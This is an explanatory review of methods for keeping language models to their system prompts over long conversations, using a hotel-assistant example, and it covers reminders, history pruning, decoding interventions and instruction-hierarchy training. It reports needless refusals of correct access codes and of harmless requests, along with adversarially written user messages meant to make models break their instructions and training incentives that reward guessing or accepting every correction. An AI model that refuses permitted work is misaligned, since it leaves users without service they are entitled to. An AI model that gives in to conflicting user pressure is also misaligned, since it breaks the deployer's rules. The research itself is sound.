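*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares the effects of a reminder's content and timing. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages (14 turns). After every four messages, four LLM judges rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms. The table shows how much each kind of reminder reduced drift compared with no reminder.

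| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona again | 35–38% |
| Two to four sentences written by a second model about what had changed | 87% |

The researchers sent the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved too far. They found no evidence that waiting for drift worked better, so a developer can start with a fixed schedule, which needs no monitoring.

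The 87% is impressive but probably overstates how well the method works. The second model received a table of the 18 ratings showing how far each symptom had moved from its early level, and the researchers measured success with the same ratings. A hotel has no such table for considerate treatment. Still, it seems sensible to tell a model what it is getting wrong instead of repeating everything it should do.

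Reminders can also depend on what the model is about to do. OPENDEV, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), gets short reminders just before the steps where it tends to go wrong. For example, if an agent's system prompt requires it to run tests after editing code, it might get a reminder right after an edit. OPENDEV's developers consider it wasteful to resend the whole system prompt every few turns. They send the reminders as user messages because, in early experiments, models followed reminders in user messages noticeably more often than those in system messages.

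The hotel's software could similarly add "Check who made the booking" whenever a guest mentions cancelling. That would help at turn 14, but repeating the original rule 3 would make things worse, because under that rule the fee applies "without exceptions".

### Removing or shortening earlier replies

Reminders leave the model's old replies in the conversation, so it can keep copying them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' messages from real conversations using shortened histories. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one based on the full history.

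| What the model received | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| The last exchange and the new message | Often about the same |
| User messages only | Slightly worse |
| The new message only | Much worse |

Summaries shortened the median answer by about 25%, because models that could see their full earlier replies tended to repeat them. Summaries and the last exchange each used about an eighth of the text.

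The researchers also looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of the 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version instead.

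Huang and colleagues tested whether length caused the pollution. They took 96 polluted replies from GPT-5.2, replaced the earlier replies in each conversation with unrelated text of equal length, and had the model answer again. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases. Some of it would probably have disappeared in a plain rerun, since the researchers had selected replies that had gone wrong, but such a uniform result is strong evidence that length was not the main cause. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", apparently mistaking the filler for its own replies.

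Removing the model's earlier replies does harm when the user refers to them. One user asked for citations, then wrote that "the second one" wasn't working. Without the previous reply, the model couldn't know which citation the user meant. The same would happen at the hotel if the assistant listed three rooms and the guest said she'd take the second.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. It estimates the probability *P* that the full history will produce a better answer, and the software keeps the replies if

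*P* − *λ* × *l* / *l̄* ≥ *τ*

where *l* is the length of the earlier replies, *l̄* their average length over all turns, *λ* the price of extra text and *τ* a threshold. With suitable settings, this kept over 99% of the performance of the full history but still used 87% of the tokens. Summaries save far more.

These were general chats, and the judge rated quality and relevance, so the results don't show whether models follow a deployer's rules better with a shorter history. A summary can also omit a commitment the hotel must keep. If the assistant quoted a price and promised a cot in the same reply, a one-sentence summary might include only the price. The hotel's software should store such commitments separately. It should also keep the user's messages in full, because a guest may have mentioned a wheelchair only once.

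The case for removing replies is weaker when the user builds a task step by step. When other researchers replaced old replies with a neutral word, some failures became successes, but scores on code fell.

### Branches and fresh starts

A developer can also keep a digression out of the main conversation. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) borrows the idea from the tools programmers use to manage versions of their code. The system saves the conversation at a checkpoint and opens a copy, called a branch, where the user can explore an alternative. The user can switch between branches and insert selected messages from one into another. For instance, a programmer speeding up a Python program could ask about rewriting part of it in Rust without the answer influencing later advice about Python.

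Researchers compared branched and unbranched conversations in 30 software scenarios with planted distractions. Branching cut the history from 31 messages to 13 on average but raised the quality of replies by only 2.5%. The largest gain, 13.2%, came in a complex scenario with a distant digression. Because the researchers planted the distractions, branching would probably help less in everyday conversations.

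Hotel guests won't manage branches themselves. The hotel's software could answer a question about exchange rates in a temporary copy of the conversation, but it would have to recognise which messages are digressions. "Do you have step-free access?" looks like a digression, but it may mean the guest has already chosen the wrong room.

A more drastic option, which Laban and colleagues recommend when a conversation has gone wrong, is to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then paste the result into a new chat. They found that everything should go into one message. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the task was split across even two messages, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

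A fresh start removes the old guesses along with the lapses, which RECAP does not do. The mediator that rewrites a conversation as one request does much the same at every turn. But whoever writes the summary can introduce new errors, and a model that has misunderstood the user may carry that misunderstanding into it, so the user should check the summary before using it.

### Sending only the rules that apply

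Models follow each rule less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. A developer can keep a long list of rules outside the prompt and have software send the relevant ones at each turn. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025) describes such a system in Parlant, a framework for customer-service assistants. The designer writes guidelines in the form "When X, then Y". Before replying, a language model repeats each guideline's condition and action and judges whether it is relevant to the conversation. The repetition is supposed to direct the model's attention to the guideline when it applies. Parlant's developers want businesses to adopt the framework, so they have an interest in good results, and independent tests would be more convincing.

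Whether selection helps depends on how often the software finds the right rule. Suppose that one of nineteen rules applies and that the software selects it with probability *s*. At the accuracies Yang and colleagues measured for one stated requirement and, with GPT-4o, for nineteen, sending only the selected rule does better than sending all nineteen if

0.987 × *s* > 0.850

or if *s* is above about 86%. The real threshold is a little lower, because models follow some rules without being told.

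Selection is most likely to fail when the conversation takes an unanticipated turn. A rule for "when a guest complains" may not match a guest who is upset but polite, and the model can't apply a rule that the software has left out. The hotel should therefore send its most important rules every time, along with the instruction to hand over to the duty manager if nothing fits. It has only seven rules, so it has little to gain from selection anyway.

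Users' own standing instructions need similar treatment. *Rhea* (2025) describes a system that looks for phrases such as "all future responses must", and passes less obvious messages to a small language model that decides whether they contain a lasting instruction. The system stores these instructions separately from the rest of the conversation, so that later messages don't dilute them. In formal terms, the stored set after turn *t* is

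*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ ∪ *R*(*u*ₜ)

where *R*(*u*ₜ) is whatever lasting instruction the new message *u*ₜ contains. This formula only ever adds instructions. If a guest asks for a quiet room and later says to forget it, a system that followed the formula literally would keep asking for quiet rooms, so it also needs a way to delete and replace entries.

### Checking replies before the user sees them

Software can check some rules exactly, such as the hotel's length limit or the rule that a name must match its booking number. Unlike a reminder, such a check doesn't depend on the model's attention or its earlier replies.

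Other rules require judgement, so a language model has to check whether replies follow them. Mu and colleagues got mixed results from the simplest version, in which a model edits its own reply to follow the system prompt better. In DriftBench, checks by a second model made a detectable difference to only one of the four models tested.

False alarms are a further problem. If an assistant followed a rule in 95% of its replies, a checker as accurate as SEQUOR's judge, which wrongly failed 11.7% of compliant replies, would flag

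0.05 × 0.988 + 0.95 × 0.117 ≈ 0.16

of them, and about 69% of the flagged replies would be fine. Rewriting those costs time and may introduce new mistakes. It makes more sense to save the check for replies that matter, such as those that quote a fee or confirm a cancellation.

A checker also uses the same written rules as the assistant. When the assistant followed the hotel's original prompt, it quoted the fee to the bereaved woman and offered her another stay. That reply would have passed a check against all five rules.

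### Changing how the model chooses tokens

A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can strengthen the system prompt without adding any text. Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax to counter the loss of attention to the prompt as a conversation grows. If π is the share of attention that an attention head gives the system prompt, split-softmax raises it to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. Each token's attention weight α becomes

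α × π^*k* / π for tokens in the system prompt

α × (1 − π^*k*) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

The weights still add up to 1. With *k* = 0.8, a share of 5% rises to about 9%, and with *k* = 0.5 it rises to 22%. A smaller *k* strengthens the prompt more but leaves less attention for the user's question.

For the same loss in MMLU score, split-softmax reduced drift on LLaMA2-70B-chat at least as much as repeating the system prompt. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. But Mu and colleagues saw little improvement from split-softmax on their tests, even when they applied it only to selected layers. More attention to a rule may not be enough when the user's message conflicts with that rule.

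Classifier-free guidance works on the model's output instead. The software runs the model twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token *w*, the new score is

log P(*w* | without prompt) + γ × [log P(*w* | with prompt) − log P(*w* | without prompt)]

where γ sets the strength and γ = 1 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a guest demands a refund of the fee, and the next word will be "can't" or "can". With the prompt, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and without it, 0.2 and 0.7. At γ = 2, the odds in favour of "can't" rise from 1.25 to about 5.5. Mu and colleagues also excluded any token whose probability with the prompt was less than a tenth of the most likely token's, so that exaggeration couldn't promote an implausible word.

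The table shows their results at γ = 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both as released and after the researchers trained it further to follow system prompts. The released model's scores without guidance differ slightly from those in their main results.

| Test | Released model | With guidance | Further trained | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 51.9% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
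| Distractor cases | 63.3% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.7% |

Guidance helped the released model handle distractors much better but made almost no difference after further training. It also roughly doubles the computation. In Li and colleagues' conversations, it worked very well in the first round but much less well later, so it seems better suited to strengthening a prompt at the start than to preventing drift.

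IHDec, by Liu and colleagues, applies their measure of each source's influence while the model writes. It intervenes only when the user's text or the model's earlier replies influence the next token more than a source that should outrank them. In the simplest case, where only the user's text outweighs the system prompt, the correction is

Δ = log P(· | input without the user's text) − log P(· | input without the system prompt)

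The software scales Δ to a fixed length and adds it to the model's raw scores for the next token:

new scores = old scores + β × 0.97^*t* × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where *t* counts the tokens written so far and β, which the researchers set to 1,300, controls the strength. By the hundredth token, only about 5% of the original strength remains. Without this decay, replies could wander off to irrelevant topics. The scaling matters even more. Without it, 26.5% of replies in conversations with conflicts came out in a language other than English, compared with 3.7% with it.

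| Model | Conflict over several turns | With IHDec | No conflict, one turn | With IHDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 50.7% | 66.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 37.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 77.2% |

IHDec greatly improves compliance when instructions conflict, but models still comply only about half the time or less, and Qwen3-8B got worse when there was no conflict. Liu and colleagues say that IHDec outperforms methods based on training. That holds for ISE, the trained version of Llama they tested, but a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason about conflicts reached 51.7% compliance over several turns. Intervening selectively helped in long conversations, where Llama's compliance was only 34.1% when the researchers applied the correction at every token.

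IHDec takes about twice as long per token and needs up to 6% more memory. Like the other two methods, it requires access that commercial models generally don't offer, so a hotel that rents a closed model can't use it.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a technique that steers a model's hidden state, its internal representation of the text, towards a chosen concept at every token. When an instruction appeared only in the first turn, steering preserved the concept better than prompting did. When every message repeated the instruction, combining prompting and steering worked best.

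Split-softmax, guidance and IHDec all increase the weight the model gives to the hotel's instructions, whatever those instructions are. The hotel wants this when a guest demands a fee waiver for the third time. But with the original prompt at turn 14, these methods would push the model harder towards charging for the dead man's room.

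## Training models to keep to instructions over many turns

Developers can also train the model itself to need less correction during a conversation. A hotel that rents a commercial model depends on the provider to do this. Most of the available training examples are nothing like a late turn in a long conversation, such as the fourteenth turn of one about a family gathering.

### Short examples, long conversations

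Mu and colleagues assembled about 151,000 sample replies to teach models to follow system prompts. Seven of their eight sources contain only single exchanges. The eighth, a collection of real conversations with GPT-4, supplies 13% of the samples. Companies keep the make-up of their commercial training data secret, but long conversations are scarce even in this collection.

Adding more training conversations would only partly help, because they can't cover every possible sequence of turns. If each message is either routine or one of the seven kinds of unanticipated turn, a 14-turn conversation can follow 8¹⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, sequences. A model therefore has to apply what it learned from a few conversations to very different ones.

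Long conversations are also hard to learn from. If a developer rewards only the final answer, the reward doesn't show which earlier reply caused a mistake. If the developer rewards each reply separately, the model can get a higher reward for answering at once than for asking a question. *Found in Conversation* attributes models' habit of guessing details the user hasn't given yet to rewarding each reply separately.

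### Examples from real system prompts

Mu and colleagues started from 1,850 system prompts written for real assistants on the GPT Store and HuggingChat, none of which appear in their RealGuardrails benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the guardrails in each prompt, then wrote about five user messages that fit them and about five that conflicted with at least one. In one prompt, the assistant plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may answer only with quacks and actions. The user asks for his name in a compatible message and orders him to speak English in a conflicting one. GPT-4o answered all 18,497 messages.

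The researchers used these answers in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce sample replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same message. For 1,000 of the prompts, the researchers paired GPT-4o's reply with a bad one from Mistral 7B, a small model that breaks system prompts more often. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases

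log [P(good) / P₀(good)] − log [P(bad) / P₀(bad)]

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and P₀ the probability before this training. The model thus learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Both stages also used data from other sources. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Test | As released | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
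| Handwritten cases | 47.3% | 50.6% | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| Distractor cases | 61.9% | 29.2% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| Task from the user, format rules in the system prompt | 66.2% | 64.3% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Accepting a correct access code | 73.2% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 84.9% |

Fine-tuning alone halved the score on distractors, which fill the input with an unrelated task. Training on preference pairs raised the score, even though the pairs also came from single exchanges, so the scarcity of long conversations does not seem to explain the drop. Learning from bad replies apparently carried over to a kind of input that the training lacked, but only partly, because even after both stages the model did worse as the number of distracting turns grew. The number of examples made no such difference when the same examples came in one long message.

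GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies and judged the first two tests, which may have slightly raised the trained models' scores. But a program scored the format rules, and those scores rose too.

The last row measures needless refusal in a test where the system prompt tells the model to grant access to anyone who gives the right code. The trained model accepted correct codes more often than the released one, but DPO undid some of the gain from fine-tuning. This loss was larger when the researchers started from base models. In three of the four they tried, adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered acceptance of correct codes by 16 to 36 points. Qwen2.5 7B accepted only 49%. A hotel assistant with the same fault would turn away guests who gave the right name and booking number.

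### Teaching models which instruction wins

Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. This matters because, as Willison (2024) noted on his blog, some instructions from less trusted sources are harmless, and a model that refuses them all gives users a worse experience.

A year later, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control Illusion* that models often failed to follow this ranking. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. When given only one constraint, the six models met it in 75–91% of replies. When two conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt in only 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o-mini) of replies on average.

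Each constraint had the higher rank in half of the trials, so a model that ignored rank entirely could score up to 50%. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exceeded that, in one of six settings each. OpenAI had trained both models on the hierarchy, and the training had some effect. In the 12% of replies where GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed the user's constraint, although about half the time it satisfied neither constraint.

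Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in the user's message and said that one came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one from most experts and the other from a minority. Models followed the higher-status source more often than they had followed the system prompt. The researchers attribute this to social patterns learned from ordinary text. But the 50% ceiling applies here too, so Qwen's rise from 10% to between 34% and 47% may only mean that neither constraint now had the disadvantage of being in the system prompt. GPT-4o-mini's 56–62% is better evidence that status matters.

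All six models date from 2024. Later training at OpenAI went much further. For each task in IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", and a small program to check it. During training, a second model wrote user messages that conflicted with the instruction and revised them to make the first model fail. The ranking itself follows a formula. If *B* is the set of replies that all higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C* the set that satisfies the next instruction down, then the allowed set becomes

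*B* ∩ *C* if any reply satisfies both

*B* if none does

The hotel assistant will reply in Spanish if a guest asks, because it can do so and still follow all five rules, but it won't waive the fee for a guest who asks, because that would break rule 3.

The training carried over to longer conversations, although each training task contains only a conflict between two messages. In OpenAI's internal test of multi-turn conversations, GPT-5-Mini correctly resolved 84% of conflicts between system and user messages before training and 95% after. Testers wrote these conversations to break earlier models, so ordinary users may cause different problems. OpenAI also gives a more everyday example, in which a maths tutor has instructions not to reveal answers and a student writes "Just give me the answer pretty please."

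To prevent needless refusals, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden. For instance, the system prompt gives a password and says that it isn't confidential, so the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. When they left these tasks out, the trained model kept to its instructions slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

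Even with those tasks, the training made the model perform worse in ordinary chats. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Reminders also became less useful. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message had made the untrained model more obedient with little loss of ability, but such measures helped the trained model only slightly and reduced its ability more, and some did harm.

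### Conflicts that the training left out

A model may learn the ranking of instructions only for the kinds of conflict in its training data. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals and constraints. In "Summarize this paper in exactly 3 bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is the constraint. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in a similar dataset from NVIDIA, so they made 9,544 of their own. In one, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside tags, and the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The right reply puts tags around the user's request without carrying it out.

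People don't normally talk to an assistant like this, but DPO on these pairs also helped models handle realistic conflicts of other kinds. The ratio of a model's performance with a conflict to its performance without one rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Training on the pairs together with part of NVIDIA's dataset also worked better than training on that part alone. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

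In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers interpret this as over-defence and say that training should also include samples without conflicts, which theirs didn't. This is a risk for a hotel, because these pairs teach a model to treat the user's message as material to process, but most of what a guest writes is a request that the hotel wants fulfilled.

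*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) provides a more modest example of carry-over. Qwen3-8B was trained only on conflicts between system and user instructions, and the test added conflicting text returned by software tools. Training raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 38.7%. Two steps that required no training had already produced larger gains. Letting the model reason first raised its accuracy from 4.4% to 26.6%, and a hint about the ranking added almost seven points. However, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, earlier tests on IHEval showed little benefit from simply stating the ranking.

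### A model that teaches itself

*Found in Conversation*, published in May 2026, describes a way to train models to handle details that users give over several turns, which none of the training above addresses. Models do much better when all the details come in one list, so the same model can serve as the teacher when given the full list and as the student when given the details turn by turn.

Training has two stages, both based on school arithmetic problems split into shards:

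1. The model learns from sample conversations to wait while details are missing, to ask for a specific one when it can tell what is missing, and to answer once it has them all. The wording of the waiting replies varies, so that the model doesn't simply memorise a phrase, a sensible precaution given how readily models learn unintended patterns from training data.
2. The student goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own replies until all the details are there. The teacher, a copy of the original model, sees only the complete list and writes an answer. Software then measures how likely each token of that answer is for the teacher and for the student, and training reduces the difference.

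The second stage minimises the average over the answer's tokens of

JSD( P(· | complete list) ‖ P(· | sharded conversation) )

where JSD is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Every token provides feedback, so the model learns much more from each conversation than it would from a single mark for the final answer.

| Model | List, before | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Share of list score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
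| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 92% |

The trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-turn performance, but training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with the complete list by 7.6 points. As in the original test by Laban and colleagues, sharded conversations have a slight advantage because they allow extra attempts.

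Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% after the first stage alone, 60.0% when the second stage used ready-made waiting replies, and 71.7% when the student wrote its own replies in that stage. A model evidently has to practise on conversations that contain its own replies, including their flaws. Instructions could not replace training, since a system prompt that told the models to wait for every detail lowered the accuracy of three models and raised that of the other two by about seven points.

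Models that learned to wait on arithmetic problems also did so on database queries and software commands, but only after extra training on 45 to 201 examples from the new task. Part of the gain on these new tasks came from learning the required answer format. Two models beat their original single-turn scores on commands because they had often broken the format before.

After the first stage of training to wait, models tended to hold back even when they had everything they needed to answer. After both stages, they ended 0.9–3.3% of conversations without giving an answer, compared with 5–22% before training.

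The researchers also ran a small test with a user who gave wrong figures and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of 200 such conversations, compared with 71.0% of 200 conversations with the same problems and no corrections. The small difference is encouraging, but a model that waits to answer has no early answer to take back, and this user never changed the goal or the subject. The arithmetic problems also didn't include a deployer's rules, so the test doesn't show whether the model would follow a rule such as keeping replies under 80 words while it waits.

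### Rewards for whole conversations

Reinforcement learning lets a model try out replies and deal with their consequences. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reveal a task one piece, or "shard", at a time while the model writes every reply itself. The model earns a point for a correct final answer once it has all the shards, and for declining to answer while some are missing, since otherwise it could score at that stage only by guessing.

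The model rarely succeeds in long conversations at first, so it starts training on complete tasks. It moves on to tasks split into two shards, then three, each time its average reward reaches a set fraction of its score on complete tasks. Its performance in sharded conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and it declined unsolvable tasks 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. But the model only had to write "Abstain" to count as declining, whereas a hotel guest would need it to ask for the missing detail.

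In this training, the shards arrive regardless of what the model says. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains an agent against a user simulator that reacts to its replies. The simulator also produces private thoughts about each exchange, which software turns into coaching notes on individual replies. The agent learns from these notes but must work without them, because it will never see a real customer's thoughts.

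An agent trained this way can only be as good as its simulated customers. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators that learn from real chats sound natural but are very bad at pursuing their assigned goal. If a simulated guest is assigned to book one room but asks for two, the agent could lose its reward even though it booked what the guest requested. The project therefore trains its simulator to stay on task as well as sound natural.

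*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to rewarding a standing instruction directly. The model is given the whole dialogue so far, and an LLM judge scores each message for consistency, for example with the persona in the prompt. This reduced inconsistency significantly more than prompting or fine-tuning on samples. The same approach could reward a hotel assistant for following its rules at every turn, but a guest's wishes may change, unlike a persona, which should stay fixed.

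### Training for corrections

A model that has learned to wait is poorly prepared for a user who gives complete but wrong information and corrects it afterwards. It has no reason to hold back at first, so it has to answer and then revise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, train for this case as well as for details that arrive in pieces. They select conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the correct information in one message. It then earns a reward for a correct final answer and a second reward equal to

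( ∏ P₀(*w*ₜ | complete request, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁) )^(1/*n*)

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of its answer and P₀ is the original model. The second reward is high when the answer is one that the original model would probably have given to the complete, corrected request. Chen and colleagues report that this works significantly better than standard fine-tuning, and at least about as well as teaching the model to abstain. Training on mathematics also helped with code.

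They justify the method by tracing more than 70–90% of multi-turn errors to earlier replies. GPT-4o made these attributions, which probably overstate the problem. When other researchers replaced the earlier replies with a neutral word, only about half of the failures became successes. Reasoning before answering can also reduce the influence of earlier replies, without this training.

In these training conversations, the user's corrections are always right, so a model could earn the full reward by accepting every correction. Such a model would rightly update the booking when a guest no longer wants a quiet room, but it would also give in to a guest who wrongly insists that cancellation is free until 24 hours before arrival. Training on the instruction hierarchy could instead teach a model to reject valid corrections, since it mostly rewards resisting the user. To teach the difference, a developer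 could put both messages in the same conversation and reward the model for updating the room request while keeping the hotel's terms.
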